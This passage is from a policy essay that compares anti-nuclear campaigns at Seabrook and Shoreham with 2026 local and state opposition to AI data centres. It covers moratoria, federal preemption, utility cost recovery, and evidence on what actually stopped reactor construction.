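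Betz (2026) reported in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, land and local control. These concerns give a town sound legal grounds to act, but a company can easily address them without reducing the danger that worries AI advocates. A developer might pay for its own power plant, recycle its cooling water, win the next vote and still train the same model.

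### Counting blocked and delayed projects

Data Center Watch, a research firm, produced the most widely quoted figure on what opponents have achieved. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. The public summary does not give the number blocked, which matters because a delayed data centre may open a few months later.

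The firm separated the two in an earlier Data Center Watch report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. The table shows that report's figures beside those of Sightline Climate, an energy research firm. The periods may overlap, so the figures should not be added together.

| Count | Blocked or cancelled | Delayed | Blocked or delayed, not separated |
|---|---|---|---|
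| Data Center Watch, earlier two-year period | $18 billion | $46 billion | |
| Data Center Watch, 2025 | | | At least $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch, January–March 2026 | | | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| Sightline Climate, February 2026 | 9 projects | More than a quarter of the 110 due to open in 2025 | |

In the earlier period, opponents blocked about 28 per cent of the affected projects by value. If the same share held in early 2026, they blocked about $37 billion worth and delayed the rest. That is only a guess, and opponents may have become more effective between the two periods.

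Sightline's count, reported in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), suggests that outright cancellations were still rare in February. Sightline expected 30 to 50 per cent of the 140 projects planned for 2026 to run into trouble, but it blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition, according to Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026). A campaigner who sees a nearby project delayed should check whether the developer was waiting for equipment such as a transformer.

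### State pauses in New York and Texas

Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria in early 2026. Maine nearly adopted the first, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the 18-month pause because she thought it could endanger projects that local people wanted.

New York went first instead. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental department to stop processing certain permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects on electricity, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order has no deadline, according to National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*. The legislature had already passed a one-year moratorium with a 20-megawatt threshold, but she issued her own order instead of signing it.

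The order leaves developers several ways around it. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) tells clients to consider shrinking a project below 50 megawatts or checking whether it qualifies for an exemption, such as the one for research. The pause does not apply to local permits, routine state approvals, or applications that the department had accepted as complete before 14 July. Developers can also build in another state.

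In a different kind of pause, Texas Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid during an energy audit, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in an advocacy outlet's article, *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*. Abbott then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate statewide moratorium on approvals and construction. Grid power is harder to replace than a building permit, though xAI's turbines in Memphis show that a developer in a hurry may generate its own.

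Local governments in Texas are in a weaker position. In May 2026 Hill County officials voted 3 to 2 for a one-year moratorium on building data centres outside the county's towns. A company with rights to buy 800 acres there sued in federal court, saying that the county had exceeded its powers and made those rights worthless. The county then replaced the moratorium with an approval process. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) takes the quick repeal as a sign that Texas counties lack broad power to halt projects. The law firm was writing about how to protect investments in data centres, but the county apparently took the legal risk seriously too.

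Legal 500 says a permanent local ban on all data centres would almost certainly be illegal, which is why towns prefer temporary pauses. A court may also overturn the refusal of a single permit if officials relied on speculation or unsupported complaints from neighbours. A refusal is more likely to survive if residents bring water studies and electricity forecasts to the hearing and get them into the official record.

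### Federal attempts to override the refusals

In Boulder City, Nevada, the planning commission recommended in May 2026 that the city reject a data centre on its land. The developer had also sought approval from the federal Bureau of Land Management to build one on nearby federal land, where it had planned a solar farm. The bureau agreed in June without a new environmental review. KVNF's opinion piece *Trump Administration Pushes Data Centers on Public Land* (2026) reports that an appeals board halted the approval in September and that the approval went back to the bureau for more study in October. In November, nearly 71 per cent of Boulder City's voters voted against allowing data centres on a large area of city land, but the vote does not affect the federal site.

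This resembles Seabrook because a federal agency offered the developer a way around a local refusal. But the Trump administration has not found a general way to do this. *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the federal government has explored data centre guidance that each state could choose whether to adopt. An AT&T executive has called for federal permitting rules that would override the states.

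The administration also tried to end a lawsuit over turbines that power an xAI data centre. Mississippi's regulators had decided that the turbines needed no permit, so the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued the company under the Clean Air Act. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the claim, partly on national security grounds. A federal judge refused on 19 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The judge did not decide whether xAI had broken the law.

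There is a separate fight over state laws that regulate AI itself. The main federal attempts to displace those laws had reached this point by early December 2026:

| Date | Federal step | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and denies some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | No court has settled the issue |
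| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Congress has not passed one |
| June 2026 | A House draft would pre-empt state laws for three years | Still not law |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that federal rules displace conflicting state laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding certain duties for AI developers | A sponsor is rewriting it |

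Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers most of these attempts and notes that none of the executive branch's actions is a statute. That is a serious weakness, because LILCO could at least cite the Atomic Energy Act. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law.

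Federal pressure on states can work without a federal law. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a state bill requiring AI companies to publish safety plans was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

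The FRONTIER Act could put AI advocates in much the same position as reactor opponents after 1983. As introduced in July, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. States would thus lose much of their authority over the safety of the models, but they would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, their protections for children and control over what they buy.

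Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and the bill may change a lot. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November under which the bill would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump could also veto the bill, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

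For now, state legislators can say they are regulating AI because they think it is dangerous, which California could not safely say about reactors. They would be wise to also put other reasons on the record, such as fraud or consumer costs, in case Congress later reserves AI safety for the federal government. Advocates could also ask states to stop buying from any AI company that refuses an outside audit. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would leave states in charge of their own purchasing, and a state that declined to buy a model would be acting much as Suffolk did.

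## Making the company's owners pay for delay

LILCO's idle reactor cost more every month, but delay put pressure on a utility only if its owners, rather than its customers, had to pay for it. So campaigners fought over electricity prices as well as permits. In New Hampshire, the fight over prices did more harm to Seabrook's main owner than the occupations had.

### How a utility recovered its money

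A utility commission used a formula to work out how much a company could collect from its customers each year:

**Revenue allowed = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (permitted return × rate base)**

The company made no profit on operating costs, which included fuel, wages and repairs. Depreciation paid back the cost of its plants over their working lives. The return on the rate base paid interest to lenders and profit to shareholders. A company with a rate base of $1 billion and a permitted return of 10 per cent, for example, could collect $100 million a year for its investors. It could earn more by building more, which helps explain why utilities found expensive plants attractive.

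A plant normally entered the rate base when it began serving customers. Until then it earned nothing, but the company still owed interest on the money it had borrowed. Accountants added this carrying cost to the value of the plant and recorded it as income, although no customer had paid it. A utility with a large reactor under construction could therefore report good profits while running out of cash.

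The company expected to recover its spending from customers after the reactor opened. But the commission could first hold a prudence review to judge whether the company had spent reasonably, and could bar it from charging customers for wasteful spending. Shareholders then took the loss. If the company abandoned the reactor, some states would not let it charge customers for the plant at all.

### The price of a three-year delay

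Suppose a utility has spent $2 billion on a reactor when a dispute holds it up for three years. The carrying cost is 12 per cent a year, and each year's cost joins the total on which the next year's is worked out:

$2 billion × 1.12 × 1.12 × 1.12 = about $2.81 billion

If the commission disallows 30 per cent of that, shareholders bear about $0.84 billion. Without the delay, the same percentage would have cost them $0.60 billion. The delay therefore costs them only $0.24 billion, and customers eventually pay the other $0.57 billion it added.

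The company may not survive long enough to collect it. During the delay, it has to pay its investors about $810 million with no income from the reactor. It can borrow more, but each new lender can see how much the company already owes.

Now suppose the commission lets the company charge customers for the return every year before the plant opens. This is called earning a return on construction work in progress (CWIP), which is money spent on a plant that is not yet running.

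| | Customers pay after opening | Customers pay the return each year |
|---|---|---|
| Spent before the delay | $2.00 billion | $2.00 billion |
| Collected from customers during the delay | Nothing | $0.72 billion |
| Cost on the books after three years | $2.81 billion | $2.00 billion |
| Shareholders' loss if the commission disallows 30% | $0.84 billion | $0.60 billion |
| Part of that loss due to the delay | $0.24 billion | Nothing |

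With CWIP, the company collects $240 million a year from its customers, which covers the whole carrying cost. Its owners can still lose money if the commission finds waste, but another appeal by an opponent no longer adds to their losses.

Utilities argued that charging for construction work in progress (CWIP) saved customers money, because customers would not have to pay interest on interest later. Opponents replied that CWIP forced customers to invest in a plant that might never run, without giving them any shares. Both arguments were sound. An elderly customer might pay for years and die before the reactor produced anything.

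South Carolina tried advance payment much later, with a 2007 law that let a private utility charge customers for financing two new reactors at its V.C. Summer site. The utility raised its prices nine times and collected about $2 billion, then abandoned both unfinished reactors in 2017. The state then cut the utility's prices, and the utility's parent company sold itself to a competitor. Advance payment had let the owners continue the project for years but did not protect them after it collapsed.

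### Seabrook's slow bankruptcy

Public Service Company of New Hampshire initially owned half of the Seabrook nuclear plant, a very large commitment for a small utility. By 1978 the state's utility commission was letting it charge customers for construction work in progress. The legislature passed a bill to ban the charge, but Governor Thomson vetoed it.

His Democratic opponent that autumn, Hugh Gallen, promised to get rid of CWIP. This was a good issue for opponents of the plant because voters could resent paying for a plant that was not yet producing electricity, whatever they thought about radiation. Gallen won by about four percentage points, but CWIP may not have decided the result alone, because a former Republican governor ran as an independent and took about 5 per cent.

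Gallen's victory led to a law, passed in May 1979, that barred utilities from charging for construction work in progress. The company could no longer afford its 50 per cent share of the project and looked for other utilities to take some of it. Its share eventually fell to about 36 per cent.

Campaigners also targeted investors directly. The Clamshell Alliance records that on 1 September 1979 protesters occupied the Boston headquarters of First National Bank, which invested in nuclear power. On 29 October, the fiftieth anniversary of the 1929 stock market crash, a larger crowd tried to block the New York Stock Exchange. Police arrested more than a thousand people, and trading went on as usual.

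The Associated Press retrospective in the Sun Journal says that the movement went from Seabrook's marshes to the money markets and effectively halted orders for new reactors. That gives the protesters too much credit, since American utilities had ordered their last reactor of the period the year before. The New Hampshire law also gave lenders a much better reason to worry than the street sit-ins did, because it stopped the company from using customers' bills to pay interest while the reactor was being built, however long that took.

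In the spring of 1984, the company ran so short of cash that it stopped paying dividends and construction stopped. The owners gave up work on the second reactor, which was about a quarter built, and concentrated on the first. The company then borrowed again at very high interest rates.

The first reactor was ready in 1986, but Massachusetts refused to plan for an emergency, which further delayed the licence. By the start of 1988 the company had invested about $2.1 billion in Seabrook, close to the amount in the example above. It had already missed interest payments, so it asked for an emergency price rise of 15 per cent. On 26 January New Hampshire's supreme court ruled that the 1979 law did not allow one. Two days later the company became the first investor-owned utility to file for bankruptcy since the Depression.

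The reactor opened anyway. Most of the money had already been spent, and a finished reactor costs fairly little to run, so the creditors and any buyer stood to gain from operating it. Northeast Utilities, a larger company in Connecticut, agreed to buy the bankrupt firm for about $2.3 billion. Under the deal, New Hampshire accepted seven yearly price rises of 5.5 per cent, or about 45 per cent in total if they all took full effect.

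The law had protected customers from paying for the reactor while it was under construction and made delay very expensive for the owners. It probably helped get the second reactor cancelled, since the company would have had to raise much more money to build it. It did not stop the first reactor, and customers eventually paid for much of it.

### Who paid for Shoreham

LILCO's shareholders took their first large loss in 1985, when New York's commission refused to let the company charge customers for $1.35 billion of Shoreham's cost, about 30 per cent of the total at the time. The company had also stopped paying dividends on its ordinary shares in 1984 and did not resume them until 1989.

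The commission was punishing bad management, so if a company could show that its opponents had caused a delay, it had an argument for passing the cost of that delay on to customers. Opponents might do better in a prudence review by documenting the company's mistakes than by boasting about how long they had delayed the reactor.

In September 1987 the commission refused LILCO another price rise. An industry spokesman took this to mean that the company would not get its money if it opened the reactor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York Agrees to Scuttle Never-Used Nuclear Plant*. Under the closure agreement of May 1988, LILCO could instead raise prices by 5 per cent a year for at least three years, and perhaps for seven more. Three such rises compound to about 16 per cent, and ten to about 63 per cent.

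Closing the plant also gave LILCO a large tax write-off, so federal taxpayers contributed too. Lenders benefited because the deal depended on restoring the company's credit rating.

Suffolk County and a group of homeowners sued LILCO for $8.7 billion, and a later settlement gave customers $390 million in lower prices. But when the Long Island Power Authority took over LILCO's grid in 1998, it also took on the Shoreham debt, which customers continued to repay. Although the owners lost a lot of money at Shoreham, customers, including those who had campaigned against the reactor, paid for most of it.

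### Marble Hill, Midland and Washington State

Public Service Indiana abandoned its two Marble Hill reactors in January 1984, after a task force appointed by the governor advised it to stop. The following year, Indiana's supreme court ruled in a case about another company's cancelled reactor that customers did not have to pay for a plant that had never served them. Public Service Indiana wrote off more than $1 billion and suspended its dividend, and the state utility commission let it raise prices to keep it solvent.

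Wabash Valley, a rural electricity cooperative, owned 17 per cent of Marble Hill. It had borrowed its share of the cost with federal backing, and it went bankrupt in 1985. Its customers were also its owners, so making the owners pay would have meant making the customers pay.

Consumers Power abandoned its Midland plant in July 1984, when it was about 85 per cent built and opponents had spent years questioning the company's repairs. It also stopped paying dividends. With Dow Chemical and other partners, it reused some of the equipment and turned the site into a gas-fired power station, which opened in 1990. Michigan's commission later let it recover from customers about $760 million of Midland's roughly $4 billion cost. Consumers' shareholders bore far more of the cost of Midland than LILCO's did of Shoreham, although LILCO had finished its reactor.

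The largest failure was at an agency with no shareholders, the Washington Public Power Supply System, which belonged to local public utilities. It began building five reactors in the 1970s, and their estimated cost rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion. In November 1981 the state's voters passed a measure that required a public vote before such agencies borrowed for large power projects. A federal court later blocked the measure, but the agency was already struggling to borrow, and it cancelled the last two of the five reactors in January 1982.

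The agency owed $2.25 billion on those two reactors. Eighty-eight public utilities had signed contracts to repay the money whether or not the reactors ran. In June 1983, Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's utilities had never had the power to sign the contracts. The agency defaulted the next month, in what was then the largest municipal bond default in American history.

Delay and overspending could ruin a public builder as easily as a private one, because both had to borrow. Washington's bondholders thought somebody else had promised to pay, and learned too late that the promise was worthless.

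### Who would pay for a delayed data centre

An AI company has no captive customers to charge for an idle building, so its owners should bear the cost of a delay more directly than a utility's owners did, unless they have passed the risk to someone else by contract. Many have done so, at least in part.

The largest technology companies can fund large projects themselves. Meta told investors in January 2026 to expect capital spending of $115–135 billion that year. If opponents held up a site on which it had spent $1 billion, an annual carrying cost of 10 per cent would add $100 million for each year of delay, less than a thousandth of that budget. Public Service Company of New Hampshire went bankrupt over one project, but Meta can withstand several that go badly.

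Even Meta borrows, though. In October 2025 it sold $30 billion of bonds. It also set up a $27 billion venture to build a data centre in Louisiana. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 per cent of the venture. Meta will rent the site and can leave after four years, but it has promised to compensate the investors, up to a limit, if the buildings turn out to be worth too little. A campaigner would have to read the terms of that promise to know who would lose money if the site were late.

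Other companies depend much more on lenders and new shareholders. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, said in February 2026 that it would raise $45–50 billion during the year, about half of it by borrowing. Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors the same month. These companies look more like the utilities because they have to keep raising money from lenders and investors, who can refuse to provide it.

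CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out computing power, is an early example of how a delay can hurt a company's share price much more than its income. In November 2025 it lowered its revenue forecast because a contractor was late with a data centre, and its shares fell by about 16 per cent in a day. The customer agreed to wait, so CoreWeave still expected to earn the full value of the contract eventually.

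Investors have also started to notice political opposition. The investment bank Jefferies told clients that cancelled projects were "sapping confidence" among AI investors, according to The Week. Axios, which reported the note, added that the backlash could become a financial liability for AI developers if it kept limiting their access to computing power. The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers* reported that technology shares fell sharply after the November 2026 election because investors feared closer scrutiny of AI. A lower share price makes it harder to build only if a company has to sell shares or borrow against them, so it matters more to Oracle than to Meta.

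Delay can also cost electricity customers money. A local utility may build a substation or power line for a data centre and plan to recover the cost over many years. If the data centre opens late or never opens, the utility still has to pay for the equipment and may try to pass the cost on to its other customers, who could include the opponents' own neighbours.

| Who has put up the money | What they lose if the site is late | Likely reaction |
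|---|---|---|
| A cash-rich parent company | Some profit, and time against competitors | Wait, or build elsewhere |
| Lenders | Interest or repayments, if the borrower fails | Demand guarantees or higher interest |
| New shareholders | Value of their shares | Pay less in the next funding round |
| Electricity customers | Higher bills for unused equipment | Complain to the utility commission |

Delaying a model differs from delaying a reactor because the company has usually spent the money on training before anybody can object to the release. If a model will be among the best for only eight months, a four-month delay takes away half of its most profitable period. No lender holds a mortgage on the model, so the loss falls mainly on shareholders, including employees who own shares. But the company can still use the model internally and apply what it learned to the next one, while a reactor without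 a licence had no such value to its owner.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

State utility commissions already have several ways to stop data centres from passing their costs on to others. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey v 3.0* (2026) lists some, including special prices for very large users, upfront contributions to construction, and exit fees.

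In March 2026 President Trump announced a voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Companies that signed it promised to pay for the power plants and lines built for them "whether or not the signatories consume the electricity", according to a resolution in the Congressional Record (2026). The 88 utilities in Washington State made a similar promise, but a rich technology company is much more likely to keep it.

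The Ratepayer Protection Act would have put parts of the pledge into law. Its standard covered new agreements for sites with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts. The developer would pay the full extra cost of the equipment it needed and give a financial guarantee before construction began, according to ConsumerAffairs' *House passes bill aimed at shielding consumers from data center electricity costs*. But states would only have to consider the standard, starting within a year and finishing within two, and could reject it.

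The bill was so mild that very few House members opposed it. The committee approved it 52 to 0 in July (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, 2026), and the full House passed it 417 to 3 on 16 September. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected it to "largely reinforce" what states were already doing (Howland, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, 2026).

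The Senate blocked the voluntary ratepayer protection bill on 30 September. It got 57 of the 60 votes it needed to advance, Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reported. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called it "toothless" and wanted a compulsory rule. The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless the Senate acts first.

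By then Schumer's side had largely got the compulsory rule through another law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December. The act is mainly about speeding up permits for power lines, pipelines and other projects, but section 2107 bars utilities from passing the added cost of serving a data centre to other customers. As introduced, the section applied to data centres that use 20 megawatts or more, including several sites under one owner, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026).

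Regulators have to calculate the added cost as what the utility would have saved if it had never agreed to serve the data centre. PJ Media's *Trump Signed the Permitting Law, So Now Who Pays* (2026) gives the example of a worn-out transformer, which the utility had to replace anyway, but the data centre should pay for making the new one larger. The data centre's owner must keep paying for such equipment even if it stops buying power early. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees long-distance transmission prices, has 90 days to propose matching rules.

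Much will depend on whether utilities collect the money in advance, because a promise to pay is of little use if the company that made it has no assets. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that six regional grid operators have proposed rules on deposits, credit and the cost of upgrades if a developer changes its plans. In October the Energy Department told one of them, PJM, that tracking whether projects were late, smaller than planned or cancelled could help it charge the right customers, according to Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026).

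The new law resembles New Hampshire's ban on CWIP in keeping the risk of an unfinished project away from household bills, but it is unlikely to hurt the largest AI companies nearly as much. Utah Public Radio's *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026) quotes an estimate that data centres will pay about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, some $35 billion more than before. The extra $3.5 billion a year, shared by the whole industry, is about 3 per cent of the low end of Meta's spending forecast for 2026. Smaller developers will find it harder to provide deposits and guarantees, so the law may strengthen the biggest companies.

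Section 2107 may also weaken the opposition if it works. High bills have brought in many people who have no particular fear of AI, as CWIP did in New Hampshire, and some of them will lose interest. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the rest of the law limits who can sue over environmental approvals and makes it harder for courts to block construction. Advocates who supported the law because it protects customers therefore also helped developers build faster.

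### Before and after the chips arrive

The cost of delay depends heavily on what the developer has already bought. A very large data centre might eventually cost $51 billion, to use an illustrative figure. The chips and the machines that hold them usually cost much more than the building.

At first the company spends $1 billion on land, plans and grid deposits. If its capital costs 10 per cent a year, a year's delay costs it $100 million. It may lose less if it can sell the land or use the time to improve the design.

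Then it spends $15 billion on buildings and power equipment and $35 billion on chips and servers. If opponents now keep the site shut for a year, the carrying cost is $5.1 billion. The chips also lose value as better ones come out. If they lose a fifth of their price in a year, that adds $7 billion, for a total of $12.1 billion, about 120 times the cost of the earlier delay. Seabrook's reactor, by contrast, could sell electricity in 1990 for as much as a new reactor could, despite years of delay.

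Rather than leave the chips in a locked building for a year, the company would install them elsewhere or sell them if it could, which would bring the yearly cost down to about $1.6 billion. That depends on finding another building with enough power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his company risked having chips in storage because it had nowhere to plug them in. A local refusal costs the developer much more when every other suitable site is full.

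Waiting until the chips arrive would be a mistake for opponents who want to stop the project. A company that has spent $51 billion and needs only another $500 million to open will pay it if the finished site is worth more than $500 million. It will also hire better lawyers. The same reasoning about the remaining cost kept Seabrook's first reactor going through its owner's bankruptcy.

Opponents who act early can hurt the company less, but they are much more likely to see it leave. PG&E had spent less than a tenth of the planned cost when it gave up Bodega Bay. In February 2026 the city council in New Brunswick, New Jersey, voted unanimously to ban data centres from a redevelopment site less than two weeks after a proposal for one became public, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). The project was small, and the developer had probably not bought any chips for it.

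Waiting makes more sense for a group that wants a concession, such as an outside audit of the company's models. A developer with expensive chips sitting idle has good reason to settle quickly, especially if it is also paying lenders. The group would need something lawful to offer in return, such as dropping a well-founded appeal. It would also need to be sure it could still challenge the company's approvals by then, because a developer that has all its permits can turn on the machines.

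## Working out what the campaigns caused

Harvey Wasserman, who handled press work for the Clamshell Alliance from 1976 to 1978, believes the protesters won. In a 2007 article for Common Dreams, he wrote that the Seabrook demonstrations were "key to keeping nearly 880 US reactors unbuilt". He seems to have got this figure by subtracting the about 120 reactors that existed at the industry's peak from the 1,000 that President Nixon wanted by 2000.

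Utilities never ordered most of those 880 reactors. Delmas and Heiman (2001), in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*, count 231 American orders through 1974 and 15 after that. Utilities cancelled 134 reactors between 1970 and 1989, so opponents can have helped stop at most about 134 that had been ordered. To credit opponents with stopping the other 750 or so, Wasserman would have to show that protests kept utilities from ordering them.

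Tom Wellock, a historian at the NRC, makes a smaller claim. He told The Boston Globe that the Clamshell "nationalized consciousness" about nuclear power and that the movement's influence on policymakers "certainly mattered". That could well be true even if the industry was already in serious trouble.

### Orders dried up before the mass protests

The dates are the simplest evidence, because a protest cannot have caused something that happened before it.

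| Years | Orders and cancellations | Electricity and money | Protests and accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–68 | Utilities order 75 reactors | Demand grows about 7% a year | Scattered local opposition |
| 1969–74 | Total orders reach 231 | The 1973 oil crisis slows demand | Opponents work mainly through hearings and courts |
| 1975–78 | Utilities order only 15 more; about 40% of all cancellations come before 1979 | Utilities have far more capacity than they need | Seabrook occupations begin in August 1976, and others copy them |
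| 1979–81 | The NRC grants its last construction permits of the period in 1979 | Interest rates peak at about 20% | Three Mile Island accident; protests peak, then fall |
| 1982–89 | Cancellations since 1970 reach 134 | Overcapacity lasts until at least 1984 | Few protests, but disputes continue at Shoreham and Seabrook |

Reactor orders had almost stopped by the time 18 protesters walked down the railway line at Seabrook. Koomey and Hultman (2011) report in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. They date the last order to 1978, while Delmas and Heiman date it to 1977.

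In *The anti-nukes scuppered nuclear*, the pro-nuclear commentator Devanney concludes that the American industry was dead before Three Mile Island and that protesters did not kill it. He says reactors had become too expensive by 1975, the year of the Wyhl occupation, which he considers the first protest against nuclear power itself.

This argument counts against the occupations but not against the intervenors, who had been fighting reactors in hearings since Bodega Bay. In 1971 they won the Calvert Cliffs case, which forced regulators to review each plant's environmental effects. Delmas and Heiman date the industry's decline from about that year, and they think easier access to the courts contributed to it. But the decision did not immediately deter utilities, which ordered more reactors in 1973 than in any other year. Orders fell sharply after the oil crisis.

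The campaigns could have had more influence on cancellations. If the 40 per cent figure applies to all 134 cancelled reactors, utilities cancelled about 54 before 1979 and about 80 later. These numbers are rough because the counts come from different databases. The later group includes Midland, Marble Hill and the second Seabrook reactor, which opponents had campaigned against for years.

The choice of starting date can badly mislead people about what the campaigns caused. In *Nuclear Power The Decision Makers Speak*, Cohen and Lichter observed in the early 1980s that there had been no new orders since the 1979 accident, and gave much of the credit or blame to activists, worried citizens and the media. But a count starting in 1975 would have shown that there were already hardly any new orders before the accident.

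### Demand, interest and bad management

Koomey and Hultman think slower growth in electricity demand was one of the most important causes. Demand grew about 7 per cent a year from 1960 to the early 1970s, then about 3 per cent a year from the late 1970s. A utility that planned ten years ahead at the old rate would expect to need 97 per cent more electricity. At the new rate it would need only 34 per cent more, so nearly two-thirds of the planned expansion would be unnecessary.

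Many companies kept building anyway because they expected growth to recover. Utilities usually aim to have 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than their customers need at peak demand, but they had 27 per cent more in 1974 and 35 per cent in 1975. A company with that much spare capacity could save money by cancelling a reactor, even if nobody had objected to it.

Interest rates then rose to about 20 per cent around 1980. This especially raised the cost of building reactors, which required heavy borrowing. Managers had also started building some reactors with as little as 10 per cent of the design finished.

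A 1978 federal law made it easier for independent companies to sell electricity, which gave utilities an alternative to building their own plants. Non-utility producers generated 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 and almost 400 billion in 1995. The law came too late to explain why reactor orders fell in 1975, but it helps explain why they did not recover.

Koomey and Hultman make a good case that the accident was not the main cause, since so many cancellations came before it. They do not work out how much each of the other causes mattered, and they doubt anyone ever will. They suggest comparing construction times with the growth of electricity demand in each state. Researchers could add the strength of local opposition to that comparison, to see whether strongly opposed plants did worse than others facing the same market.

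### Why reactors became so expensive

Campaigners may also have made reactors more expensive by pressing for stricter rules. AI Impacts blames the NRC's regulations for stopping construction, especially rules that changed while companies were building. It says reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. But it is uncertain whether activists meant to slow the industry this way or whether the regulator had little reason to care about cost.

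The most detailed research on costs points to several causes. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) began with 107 American reactors. Planners usually assume that costs fall by a few per cent each time the industry doubles the total capacity it has built, and they call this percentage the "learning rate". The American rate was minus 115 per cent, so each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost by about 2.15.

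Costs rose within all four standard designs that the researchers examined, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Companies' switch to more complicated designs was therefore not the only reason costs rose.

The researchers then divided the cost of one common design into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987:

**Item's share of the increase = rise in the item's cost ÷ rise in the whole plant's cost**

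Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase. A government database from the time lists the causes as new safety rules, constant redesign, inadequate preparation, managers' worries about inspections and prudence reviews, and low morale. Safety rules clearly contributed, but the database does not show how much.

Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attribute about 30 per cent of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to interruptions by inspectors and other safety staff. Poor organisation also added to costs. In one survey, construction workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, and missing materials and tools accounted for 27 per cent of that time.

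Crediting campaigners with that 30 per cent would be a mistake. Four-fifths of the increase came after 1987, when the mass protests were long over, and the building accounted for only 3 or 4 per cent of the cost of a plant. Regulators also had their own reasons to tighten rules, including a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975.

The study may also miss some of what campaigners achieved. It uses "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the company had built the plant in a single night, so it doesn't count the extra interest from a long delay. Working out how much opponents cost a utility would require its loan records and a reliable account of what caused each delay.

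### Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island is in a river near Harrisburg, the capital of Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at its second reactor, which had been in commercial service for only three months. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation got out.

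The company handled the publicity badly. A spokesman said there was no risk of a meltdown, but the NRC soon said there was a risk. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a power company covering up a near-meltdown, had opened twelve days before the accident. In the first week, the accident took up about 40 per cent of the evening television news.

The accident cut support for building more reactors from about 60 per cent to about 45 per cent, level with the opposition. Support recovered within a few months, then fell again.

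The accident would very probably have been major news even without Seabrook and the other demonstrations. A reactor had partly melted near a state capital, officials were contradicting each other, and people were leaving in large numbers. Wasserman, however, says that without the demonstrations it might have earned "a few paragraphs in the local papers". The movement probably did help people act on their fears. It gave reporters critics to call and frightened residents groups to join, which may be one reason so many people came to Shoreham ten weeks later.

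The accident made construction harder for companies that were already building reactors. The NRC stationed inspectors permanently at sites and demanded more paperwork, and Eash-Gates and colleagues found a steep drop in the amount of steel and concrete each worker installed between 1979 and 1980. Koomey and Hultman agree that the new rules raised costs and caused delays, but point out that some were justified because the accident had shown that reactors were less safe than the industry claimed.

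### What the protest statistics can show

Marco Giugni, a political scientist, tried to measure whether protest changed American policy. Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest*, compared three explanations using data on environmental, antinuclear and peace protests from 1975 to 1995:

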